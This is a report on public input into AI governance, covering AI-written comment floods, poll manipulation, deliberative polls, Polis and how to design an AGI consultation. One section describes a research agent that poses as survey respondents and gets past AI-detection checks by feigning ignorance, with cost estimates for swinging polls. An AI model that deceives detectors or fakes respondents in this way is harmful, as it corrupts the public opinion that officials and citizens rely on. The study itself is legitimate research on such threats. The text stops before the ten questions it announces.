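*Tax Regulations* (2026), a July report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the 44,821 comments that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, received on a 2023 proposal about reporting sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Some commenters said they had used AI, while others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own concerns. IRS officials said they had no means of identifying AI-written comments, and the report doesn't estimate how many there were.

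The IRS has software that finds duplicate comments, but has used it on only about five proposed regulations. The software is better suited to template letters, like those used for many of the 29,989 comments on a hydrogen tax credit, than to letters that AI has varied.

The auditors recommended that the IRS set policies for handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying its guidelines already reflected long experience and were deliberately flexible. Officials also said the large dockets had not substantially delayed the two rules. The Treasury has a point about the law, which requires agencies to consider a unique comment whether a person or software wrote it. But the auditors found no specific guidance on mass comments in the IRS manual. A policy of grouping comments by argument would reduce the workload without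 anyone having to prove which ones AI wrote.

ACUS had already made 17 recommendations in 2021. Agencies should:

- flag computer-generated comments where they can identify them
- let people remove their names from comments they didn't send
- consider posting one example of identical comments, while still counting them all

It took no position on how much weight officials should give to the number of comments. GAO notes that the recommendations predate the public's routine access to AI, which makes the advice on flagging much harder to follow.

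A bill in Congress, H.R. 9643, would turn some of this into law. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count attached. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) drops that option. Agencies would have to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment, label mass comments and publish a policy on computer-generated ones.

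The House Oversight Committee approved the amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on July 22, 2026, with all voting Republicans in favour and all Democrats against, according to Legis1. In mid-August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed that vote as the latest action. An earlier version passed the House in May 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024).

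The bill would probably stop simple bots, but a person who pastes in an AI-written letter under a stolen name is still a human submitting a comment. The bill also covers only comments on proposed federal regulations. It would not have applied to the request for ideas on the AI Action Plan, the largest US consultation on AI policy, and it would not apply to a state agency like the one in California.

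### AI agents in online polls

Polls face a similar threat, mainly those that use opt-in panels. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. It takes on a persona with a given age, education and politics, and keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Some questions are designed to catch AI by asking for something most people can't do, and the agent got past these by pretending not to know the answer.

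Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. The broadband industry's campaign paid about 49 cents for each fake comment. Westwood's study shows what an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many fake respondents are already in survey panels.

Close results are the easiest to change. If a share *p* of *n* real respondents support a policy, the number of fake supporters needed to bring support up to 50 percent is

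fakes needed = *n*(1 − 2*p*)

If 48 percent of 1,000 real respondents supported a proposal, adding 40 fake supporters would raise support to 50 percent, and their answers would cost about $2. If support started at 21 percent, the share who preferred a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, it would take 580 fakes. They would make up more than a third of the final sample, and the pollster would be more likely to notice them.

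Most people who let an AI agent answer surveys probably want the payment and don't care about the result, but they can still distort it. Their answers would be the ones a model generates as typical of a persona, which may be more moderate or more uniform than real people's opinions. If the survey is about AI, the pollster would be reporting AI output as public opinion.

Some panel companies now check more than the answers. Prolific, which recruits participants for research, checks identity documents and offers a tool for flagging AI-written text. CloudResearch, a competitor, looks for signs such as pasted answers and unusual mouse movements. Independent tests of these tools against agents built to evade them are hard to find. An identity check confirms only that a real person opened the account, and that person can still have an agent take the survey.

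### Simulated respondents

Some researchers deliberately use AI in place of respondents, since a simulated poll costs very little and takes minutes. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as real survey participants and rate their feelings toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from one simulated person to another. Nearly half of the estimated relationships between the ratings and traits such as age or party differed significantly from those for real people. The same instructions also produced different results a few months later.

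Joon Sung Park and colleagues had more success in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), because they gave the model far more information. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model use each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The predictions matched about 69 percent of the answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 81 percent of the time. The researchers report the model's accuracy as 85 percent of people's own consistency (69 divided by 81).

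Today's models are much more capable, so both studies may understate how well simulation now works. But they still need real data. Park's method depended on two hours of conversation with each person it simulated, and the questions came from a survey that researchers have discussed for decades. Opinions on AGI are less settled, and if a model was trained before AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, its training data doesn't include how people reacted. Simulation seems more useful for finding confusing questions before a poll than for replacing the poll.

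### What the remedies cost

Identity checks would make it harder to respond under a stolen or invented name, but they would also discourage some of the most useful respondents. An engineer at an AI company who wants to warn regulators about its safety practices may write only if the employer can't find out. Others lack the right documents or don't trust the government with them. ACUS recommends a milder measure, software that checks that a commenter is human without identifying them. This protects anonymity but does little to stop people from using stolen names. A government could also verify names privately and publish comments without them, though a nervous employee would have to trust it to keep their name secret.

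Inviting people by post suits polls better. A pollster who mails a code to randomly chosen addresses can accept one response per code, so even a person with a thousand AI agents can answer at most once. A recipient could have a chatbot fill in the form, but that would distort only one response. The pollster knows each address but can leave it out of the published data. The method is expensive, though. For Pew's 2026 postal survey, the cash enclosed in the first letters alone came to nearly $40,000. It also can't replace an open consultation, because people without an invitation couldn't take part.

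Interviews let officials test whether someone knows what they claim to know. At a tax hearing that GAO's auditors attended in July 2025, officials asked the two speakers follow-up questions, and a senior reviewer called one speaker's answers helpful. But nobody could question all 44,821 people who commented on the digital asset rule. Interviews also exclude people who can't get time off work or are uncomfortable speaking to officials, and telephone interviews may become less reliable as AI voices improve. Interviews are most useful for checking a few important factual claims, such as what a new safety test would cost a company.

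## What people conclude after learning and discussion

People who spend days studying AI together tend to like it slightly more afterward, though they still want firm rules. The best-documented discussions were about today's chatbots or AI in general. Mini-publics that directly ask citizens whether anyone should build AGI are hard to find, so most of the evidence on AGI comes from remarks in broader discussions.

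### From 7,000 letters to 40 citizens

Organisers have held more than 1,000 mini-publics worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* They usually invite a random sample of the population and then choose members by lottery from those who accept, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains. Members hear a balanced briefing, question experts, discuss the subject in small groups and agree on recommendations.

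EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each step of a four-day assembly that the Swiss university centre held in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the region's population.

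Fewer than 3 percent of the people invited volunteered. Of those volunteers, 49 percent had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and fewer placed themselves on the political right. The lottery that chose the final 40 balanced age, sex, education and politics, which brought the share with a university-level education down to 37.5 percent. It did not balance opinions of AI, although the organisers knew what each volunteer thought, so the 40 may have been more interested in AI, or more hopeful about it, than the wider public.

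On the first two days, members heard an introduction to AI, talked with two national MPs and questioned experts. They worked in small groups to list the issues that mattered most, and on the third day they cut the list to five. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted on them and corrected the wording together. The centre counts 20 proposals, though its English translation lists 19.

Some proposals address who should pay to protect workers, a question the American polls on job losses left open. The Swiss members proposed a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and wanted employers' associations and unions to spend part of their funds on retraining. They also wanted a federal office for AI and a label for works made by humans.

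The members had less to say about losing control of AI. In the questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their opening message, the members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but their detailed proposals don't include a way to set those limits.

### Measuring change with a control group

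In an exit survey, 39 of the Swiss members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The assembly had no control group, so the survey doesn't show that the discussions caused the change. James Fishkin of Stanford University designed the deliberative poll to deal with this problem. Participants answer the same questions before and after the event, and so does a control group that doesn't attend.

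Meta, which makes AI chatbots, ran the largest deliberative poll on AI in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in four countries discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. They read arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small video groups run by an automated moderator, and questioned panels of competing experts. They also answered two surveys, which another 1,108 people answered without deliberating.

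The effect of taking part is the participants' change minus the control group's change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In Germany, for example, average support for letting chatbots use people's emotional cues, provided the user knows, rose by about 0.40 points among participants and fell by 0.22 in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 0.62 points.

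| Country | Participants | Said AI has a positive impact, before | Said so after | Proposals with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 78% | 82% | 7 |
| Germany | 402 | 56% | 61% | 8 |
| Spain | 414 | 66% | 75% | 11 |
| United States | 393 | 50% | 54% | 4 |

Most opinions changed no more among participants than among controls. The study compared the two groups on 36 measures in each of four countries, for 144 comparisons in all. Chance alone would make about seven of these significant at the 5 percent level. Thirty were significant, so most of those effects are probably real. The largest was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points relative to the controls. Among Americans, it fell by 0.6 points.

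The control group was also less comparable to the participants than it should have been. YouGov randomly assigned interested people to take part or serve as controls, but only 39 percent of those invited to the event attended, while 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a form, so the participants were probably keener than the controls. In Germany, the two groups already differed before the discussions began. When asked whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise replies, future participants averaged 4.04 and controls 4.98.

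Some of the apparent effects may come from these different starting points. The largest German effect was a 1.01-point rise in support for having chatbots rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information. German participants had started 0.70 points below the controls on that question, and groups that start unusually low by chance tend to move back up. That tendency can't explain the Brazilian result, because participants there started below the controls and then moved further away from them.

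Chang and colleagues found that the share of people who said AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points, but they don't compare this rise with the control group. The share who had tried a chatbot also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so some people may have become more positive about AI because they had used it. The subject probably matters too. A weekend on how chatbots should behave covers many of their everyday benefits, whereas Hou and colleagues' readers studied articles about catastrophe and became much less favourable towards AI.

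### Changing sides without changing the average

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, reanalysed the 2023 poll to see whether discussion had changed who stood where. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

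Four people form six pairs. If all four become two points more favourable, nobody changes places and τ is 1. If one pair swaps places, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. (This simple version ignores ties.)

On 93 percent of the questions, τ was lower among participants than among controls, so discussion reshuffled opinions more than answering the survey twice did. Disagreement, measured by the spread of answers, shrank among controls. Among participants, it grew on some questions and shrank on others, which gives some support both to the view that discussion produces agreement and to the view that it drives people apart.

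Goyal and colleagues see reshuffling as a possible sign that people reconsidered their positions. However, random answers would also lower τ, and participants who are tired after a long weekend may answer carelessly. Better evidence of persuasion comes from a 2021 event on American political reform and the economy, where the researchers had transcripts from 116 groups. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, especially when speakers gave reasons and examples. New information made no comparable difference. These are correlations, though, so a proposal's popularity may explain both the good arguments for it and the shift toward it.

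### The questions companies and governments have chosen

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran two more deliberative polls on AI in late 2025. In October, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms used in decisions such as those about jobs and housing, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Control groups of 273 and 67 people answered the surveys but didn't join the discussions. Even a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so the Colorado group could reveal only large differences.

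In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if they could, for instance, approve an action before the agent completed it. The lab's summary gives no figures for opinions before and after the discussion.

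Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the second event. One of its guiding questions was how people should use AI agents, which gives people who want no agents little chance to say so. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration but names no product that Meta changed because of it.

National panels have taken a broader view of AI. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 Belgian residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and wrote messages on AI for European policymakers. The 11 members of the UK People's Panel on AI followed public events around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and their recommendations included a global governing body for AI. Governments did not have to follow either panel's advice.

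### Global Dialogues

An in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report*. The project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, runs a cheaper online alternative called Global Dialogues. The first Global Dialogues pilot asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions. In 2025 the program held six rounds with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, according to the project's *Democracy and AI*.

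Participants come from Prolific's panel and use Remesh, a discussion platform. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which participants learn about an issue, answer open questions in their own words and rate some of each other's answers. Software estimates how they would have rated the rest, which means much of the reported agreement is estimated.

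In 2025, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Only 28 percent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Many people evidently think AI could make better decisions than politicians but don't want it to have the final say. These questions don't mention AGI, but they are closer to the subject than most questions citizens are asked.

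The Collective Intelligence Project describes the answers in its *Global Dialogues* as considered judgments, formed after people have seen trade-offs and disagreement. But sessions last only 15 to 60 minutes, compared with four days for the Swiss assembly, and forty questions in an hour leave 90 seconds for each. One round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country, too few to compare most of the countries. The project also calls the dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI, but people without internet access can't take part.

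Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the project's findings to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate, according to the project. It doesn't link any finding to a particular decision. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute and Google's charitable arm, and its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Mapping opinion with Polis

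Weinberg (2026) points out in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that small groups can discuss a subject in depth but include few people, while online consultations reach many people but involve little discussion. Polis is an online tool that is meant to produce useful agreement among a large crowd. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Ovadya (2023) calls this "generative voting" because the participants supply both the votes and the choices.

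The software builds a table with one row for each person and one column for each statement. It turns the table into a map on which people who vote alike sit close together, then divides them into a few groups. The text of the statements plays no part in this. To find statements with support across the groups, Polis multiplies the agreement rates:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees × …

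Suppose a discussion has one group of 900 people and another of 100.

| Statement | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.46 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote, but B has five times the score. With two groups, the score is the chance that one person picked at random from each group would both agree. (Polis also adds one imaginary "agree" and one "disagree" in each group, so that a statement with only two or three votes can't score 1.)

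This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it gives members of small groups far more influence. One more person agreeing with B raises its score by 0.007 if they are in the group of 100, but by only 0.0007 if they are in the group of 900. A campaign whose members all vote alike could form its own group and ensure a low score for any statement it disliked. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement that 70 percent of every group supports scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four, so scores from different discussions aren't comparable.

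### Recursive Public and Collective Constitutional AI

Volunteers in Taiwan have used Polis for about a decade in vTaiwan, a process that advises the government on digital policy. In 2023 vTaiwan, the think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute tried a similar approach on AI with a grant from OpenAI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212. The organizers recruited largely through their own networks and open calls. Roughly half of the international group worked in or around AI, and about 65 percent were men.

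People agreed more readily on general priorities, such as transparency, than on choices between human rights and local law. When the international group discussed general priorities, at least 70 percent agreed with 307 of its 389 statements. The youth group discussed whether AI's answers on matters such as women's rights should vary with local laws and culture, and it reached that level of agreement on only 2 of 51 statements.

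Participants in the international discussion raised AGI themselves; the organisers had not set it as the topic. Some, with AGI in mind, proposed putting AI development under a single company or state body, but most voters rejected this. Voters also rejected a world government or global agency for AI, whereas the UK panel had wanted a global body. They did support a permanent international forum on regulation. Neither exercise is strong evidence of public opinion, since the UK panel had 11 members and the international discussion recruited volunteers.

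The consensus on AGI may also rest on few votes. For this analysis, Devine and colleagues kept any statement with more than five votes if at least 75 percent of voters gave the same answer, so agreement among five of six voters could count as a consensus. They passed the results to OpenAI, which had no obligation to act on them, and recommended that later projects give participants some power over a real decision.

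In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each, or 3 percent of the statements. Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules drawn from the statements with broad support. These rules overlapped by about half with the company's own, and the model showed less social bias in tests while doing about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The participants therefore influenced a product, but Anthropic decided which of their ideas to adopt.

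### Sending an AI agent to deliberate

Most people don't have time for discussion, so some researchers want AI agents to do it for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 people. Each person took part in dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities in three ways: debating with AI agents directly, having an agent interview them and debate on their behalf, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone.

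Most participants preferred to take part themselves, though being represented by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion. Participants also changed their views more when they joined the debate themselves. An agent can report what someone thinks now, but much of the value of a mini-public comes from what its members learn. The direct discussion had only one human in it, so the study doesn't compare agents with a meeting of citizens.

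In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 debates between agents that represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or asked for specific amounts. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on the other four models. People with better agents, or better instructions for them, could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to their arguments.

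The researchers had first asked agents to write rules for AI swarms (large teams of AI agents). All 1,000 debates ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. To create disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

### The case that AGI needs democratic approval

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that companies should not pursue AGI unless the public has decided that it wants it. (The cover gives the date as March 2023, but the text was evidently written in early 2024.) Their argument has four premises:

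1. AGI could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
2. In a democracy, the people should decide together, at least through their representatives, on choices that affect everyone so deeply.
3. AGI is a choice, because societies can stop a technology, as they did with human cloning.
4. At present a few people at a few companies are making that choice, and a company's board can't represent everyone it affects.

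If these claims are true, rules that make AGI safer aren't enough, because companies still decide whether to build it. Asking for public input isn't enough either, because the company still chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. The Statement on Superintelligence later similarly called for public buy-in before development.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Smartphones and social media changed daily life without a prior vote, and few people think their inventors needed one. Lazar and Pascal can reply that AGI's effects could be much larger and harder to reverse. They also argue that even a safe AGI could end democracy, because voters would be tempted to hand more and more decisions to a system that governs better than people do. This already seems plausible, since 58 percent of respondents in Global Dialogues thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives.

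The third premise is weaker than the comparison with cloning implies. Cloning a person promised little profit or military advantage, whereas companies and governments expect both from AGI. One country's voters can stop only its own developers, and people elsewhere would live with the results without a vote. These limits give states a reason to decide together, but they also make democratic approval much harder to arrange than the essay suggests.

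### The case against more public participation

*Against "Democratizing AI"*, a 2022 article by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, gives five objections to the general demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He was not writing about AGI, and some of his objections apply less well to it.

He begins with legitimacy. Some kinds of power, above all the state's, need public approval, but he doubts that decisions about AI generally do. His doubt is persuasive for a film recommendation system, but less so for AGI if Lazar and Pascal are right that its owners could end up doing much of the work of government.

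Himmelreich also thinks that more participation would duplicate the work of legislatures, regulators and courts. Lazar and Pascal could accept part of this, because they allow people to decide through their representatives. They disagree about whether those institutions are actually deciding whether to permit AGI. A citizens' assembly adds advice if a parliament has already debated AGI and chosen to permit it, but if the parliament has never considered the question, companies have decided by default.

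His third objection is that participation takes time and attention, and people with little of either lose out. If each of Britain's 55 million adults spent an hour on one question about AI, it would take almost seven million working days in total. A mini-public of 40 people meeting for four days takes only 160. Organisers can also pay its members and arrange childcare, which they can't do for everyone in an open consultation.

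Himmelreich's fourth objection is that participants can overlook the same moral problems as the wider public, and the fifth is that participation is the wrong remedy for injustice. Someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm needs enforceable rights more than a chance to speak at a meeting. Both objections apply to AGI, since a majority might accept risks that fall mainly on a minority or on people in other countries. But they are reasons to limit what a majority can decide, and companies can overlook the same people.

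He concludes that governments should make their agencies and executives more democratic instead of holding more public meetings. A law requiring parliament to approve AGI, enforced by a well-staffed regulator, could meet both his objections and Lazar and Pascal's demand.

### Who writes the briefing, who attends and who listens

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that mini-publics depend heavily on their organisers, who choose the experts and set the agenda, and that assemblies have rarely managed to redefine the question they were given. The Swiss assembly let its members choose their own issues, but the main expert came from the centre that organised it. One of the final proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with the centre's own university named among the recipients. Members might have wanted this anyway, and they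 rated the organisers as highly neutral, but they could judge only the speakers they heard.

Defenders reply that mini-publics are harder to steer than this suggests. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites can't easily manipulate mini-publics through framing. Stanford's lab asks outside organisations to check its briefings and lets participants question experts who disagree. These precautions work well against slanted arguments, which someone in the room can challenge, but less well against omissions, because members may never ask about AGI if no speaker mentions it.

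Group size matters most when organisers treat the result as a vote. Suppose 60 percent of the public support a policy and the rest oppose it. A random group of 40 would have a majority against it about 7 percent of the time, even before discussion began. A view that 2 percent of people hold would be missing from 45 percent of such groups. Group size matters less if the aim is to find good reasons and workable proposals, because a proposal doesn't become worse when only 40 people have discussed it. Deliberative polls with several hundred participants reduce the problem, but they leave less time for each person to speak.

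A report that the University of Edinburgh publicised in June 2026 calls a citizens' assembly key to giving the public a voice on AI (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026)), but sponsors, including governments, can still ignore an assembly's advice. The best evidence that such advice can lead to change comes from Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2017. Parliament took up the proposal, and 66 percent of voters approved repeal in a referendum the next year. The Swiss members' proposals could also reach a binding vote. If supporters collected 100,000 signatures within 18 months, they could force a national referendum on writing one of the proposals into the constitution.

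## How to structure a consultation on AGI governance

Several groups have put long sets of questions about governing advanced AI to experts or to anyone who cared to answer. Most of those who replied were specialists or enthusiasts, so the answers are poor evidence of public opinion. A government writing its own questions can still learn from these, including from their mistakes.

### Twenty-six questions from Transpolitica

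The futurist David Wood compiled Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a survey that anyone could answer until the end of June 2023, according to The Millennium Project's *Survey on key open questions about AGI* (2023). Thirteen of the 26 questions had set answers and space for a comment, and the rest had only space for a comment. Transpolitica ran it as a Delphi survey, in which participants read each other's comments and can revise their answers over several rounds, and stressed that it was not an opinion poll. It published selected comments but not the number of respondents or the answer totals, so readers can't tell how common any view was.

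The best question asks for the chance that, in the first decade after AGI arrives, AI will play a part in a sudden disaster that kills a billion people or more. It specifies an event, a number and a period, and the ten answer options range from over 90 percent to zero, so two people who both call AI dangerous could choose very different answers. But there is no "don't know" option, and one participant, Brian Hunter, wasn't sure how anyone could put a percentage on something so intangible.

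Other questions were less carefully written. The question about AGI dates offered "50 years" and then "beyond 2200", so a person who expected AGI in 2120 had no answer to choose. Its notes gave ten reasons for faster progress and four for slower progress. Another question began "Is it best to trust the mechanisms of the free market", and its notes listed three kinds of market failure before a single sentence on the risks of regulation. One participant, Neil, wanted a market with reasonable regulation, but the five answers ranged only from "yes" to "no".

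Some participants noticed a slant in the questionnaire. Chris Gledhill thought it leaned toward a committee with power over AI development and gave too little attention to AI's benefits. Vid objected that only two questions mentioned job losses. They could raise these objections because the survey had open questions, including one about what was missing. None of the 26 questions asked directly whether anyone should build AGI, or what participants were doing to prepare for it, and no participant seems to have pointed this out.

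For the second round, Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023) dropped the term AGI to avoid "fruitless debates over terminology". It asked about "AI-30", the AI systems of 2030, and listed some of their likely abilities, such as devising experiments and deceiving people. This probably prevented some arguments about definitions, but participants who expected different progress by 2030 were in effect answering about different systems. Some of the preset answers also combined two claims. One such answer was that emergence, the appearance of unexpected abilities in large models, is over-hyped and doesn't deserve further study. Jenina Bas agreed that emergence was over-hyped but wanted to keep it in view.

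The Millennium Project (2024), a think tank that studies the future, ran a separate Delphi study on AGI governance in late 2023. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. In a poll on the online forum LessWrong, participants wrote the statements they voted on. According to *Poll Results on AGI*, 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements, or about 28 votes each. This format lets whoever turns up set the agenda instead of the organiser, and in this case they were readers of a forum where AGI is a favourite subject.

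### Ninety-eight statements about thresholds

A threshold is a point, chosen in advance, at which an AI system triggers extra safety measures. It might be an amount of computing power, a dangerous ability or a level of estimated risk. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about such thresholds and also held an open consultation on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

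| | Expert survey | Open consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mid-September to mid-October 2024 | July 26 to October 1, 2024 |
| Who could answer | 379 invited experts | Anyone with an online account |
| Who did | 166, of whom 116 finished | 45 participants |
| Format | 98 statements to rate, with room for comments | Six open questions |
| Example | "Thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" | "What requirements should be imposed for systems that exceed any given threshold?" |

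Experts rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The highest-rated statement, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold. The lowest-rated, at −1.43, was that AI companies alone should set thresholds. The five least popular statements all contain the word "solely" or "single". Experts could endorse almost any of the others without having to give up another.

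An earlier expert survey on what AGI companies should do had the same weakness. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports that 51 experts rated 50 statements and on average agreed with all of them. This is useful evidence that none of the practices is widely unpopular among those experts, but it would do little to help a regulator who has the resources for only five decide which to choose.

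Disagreement can be hard to interpret too. Experts in the thresholds survey rejected a single threshold for computing power (−0.53), but people who want several such thresholds and people who want none would both reject it. Experts agreed (1.20) with another statement, which began "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk" and concluded that regulators should not rely on computing power alone. An expert who accepted the premise but not the conclusion could not show that in a rating.

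The survey also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied they are, and four participants thought fixed answers didn't suit diverse views. The open consultation gave respondents more freedom, and they proposed thresholds based on a system's autonomy or economic impact. Four strongly opposed basing thresholds on computing power at all. Even so, the example in the table assumes that thresholds exist and that crossing one should have consequences.

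Few of the 45 seem to have been ordinary members of the public. The OECD publicised the consultation on its AI policy blog, by email and on LinkedIn, and the first question asked which publications people had found useful. Respondents included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as well as Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had each written or co-written one of the three works respondents cited most. Four names appear on both published lists of participants, although the paper reports three.

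When experts rated six groups that might have a say in setting thresholds, the public scored lowest at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic institutions. Some participants warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a reasonable objection to asking people whether computing power is a good indicator of danger, but a much weaker one to asking how much danger they would accept in return for new medicines, because technical knowledge doesn't settle that question.

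### What makes a consultation fair

English courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case against Brent council in London:

- the proposals are still at a formative stage
- the public body gives enough reasons for people to consider them and respond intelligently
- people have adequate time to do so
- the public body conscientiously takes the responses into account.

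The case for mentioning alternatives comes from *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), in which the UK Supreme Court held that fairness can require a public body to describe options it has rejected and explain why. Haringey council had lost some of its funding for council tax relief, a discount for people in financial need, and asked residents how to share out a cut in the relief. It didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut services or spend its reserves, and only about 20 of 1,287 responses referred to other ways of covering the shortfall. The court ruled the consultation unlawful.

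Those 20 responses, under 2 percent of the total, illustrate a risk in consulting on AGI. If a government asks only how companies should train very powerful AI, few people may volunteer that companies shouldn't train it at all, and officials could mistake silence on that point for consent. Canada's questions, which assumed that the country should have more AI, carried the same risk.

Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment in *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey*, named three purposes of consultation (Broach, 2014). It can lead to better decisions, it avoids leaving people with a sense of injustice, and it reflects the democratic principle. A form that anyone can fill in can improve a decision, but it serves the democratic purpose less well if the respondents are unlike the electorate.

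The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) adds practical rules. Departments should ask only necessary questions, avoid asking about matters they have already settled, and set out costs and benefits where possible. Afterward, they should state how many people responded and publish a reply within 12 weeks or explain the delay. The principles have no legal force, and the government took more than nine months to publish even the first figures from its consultation on copyright and AI.

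Britain may not have to consult on AGI at all. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Fairness and the Common Law Duty to Consult*, Lord Reed wrote in the Haringey case that common law contains no general duty to consult people before adopting a measure. Ministers also want to consult less. The UK government's *Ministers rip up consultation culture* announced a higher bar for writing new consultation duties into law. The government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all ministers on September 7, 2026, limits formal consultation to cases where a statute requires it, where skipping it would be "conspicuously unfair", or where ministers see a good case for it. MLex's *UK govt promises to reduce consultations in drive to speed up decisions* (2026) reports that the change could affect the government's frequent calls for evidence on AI.

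In the UK government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, ministers promised a new vision for public participation that autumn. They have a point about box-ticking, because a consultation that cannot change anything wastes everyone's time. In *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, Dzimwasha and Hodgkin supported the earlier review but argued that good policy still needs meaningful engagement. Decisions about AI that outperforms human experts seem clearly to need it, because they would affect nearly everyone and voters have rarely been able to express a view on them at an election.

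### A draft on one decision

The ten questions below are illustrative and have not been tested. They all concern whether, and on what conditions, a British government should allow companies to train AI that exceeds human experts. Before using the questions, officials would need to watch a few dozen people fill in the form and ask them what they took each question to mean. Officials should then try alternative wordings on random halves of a pilot sample.

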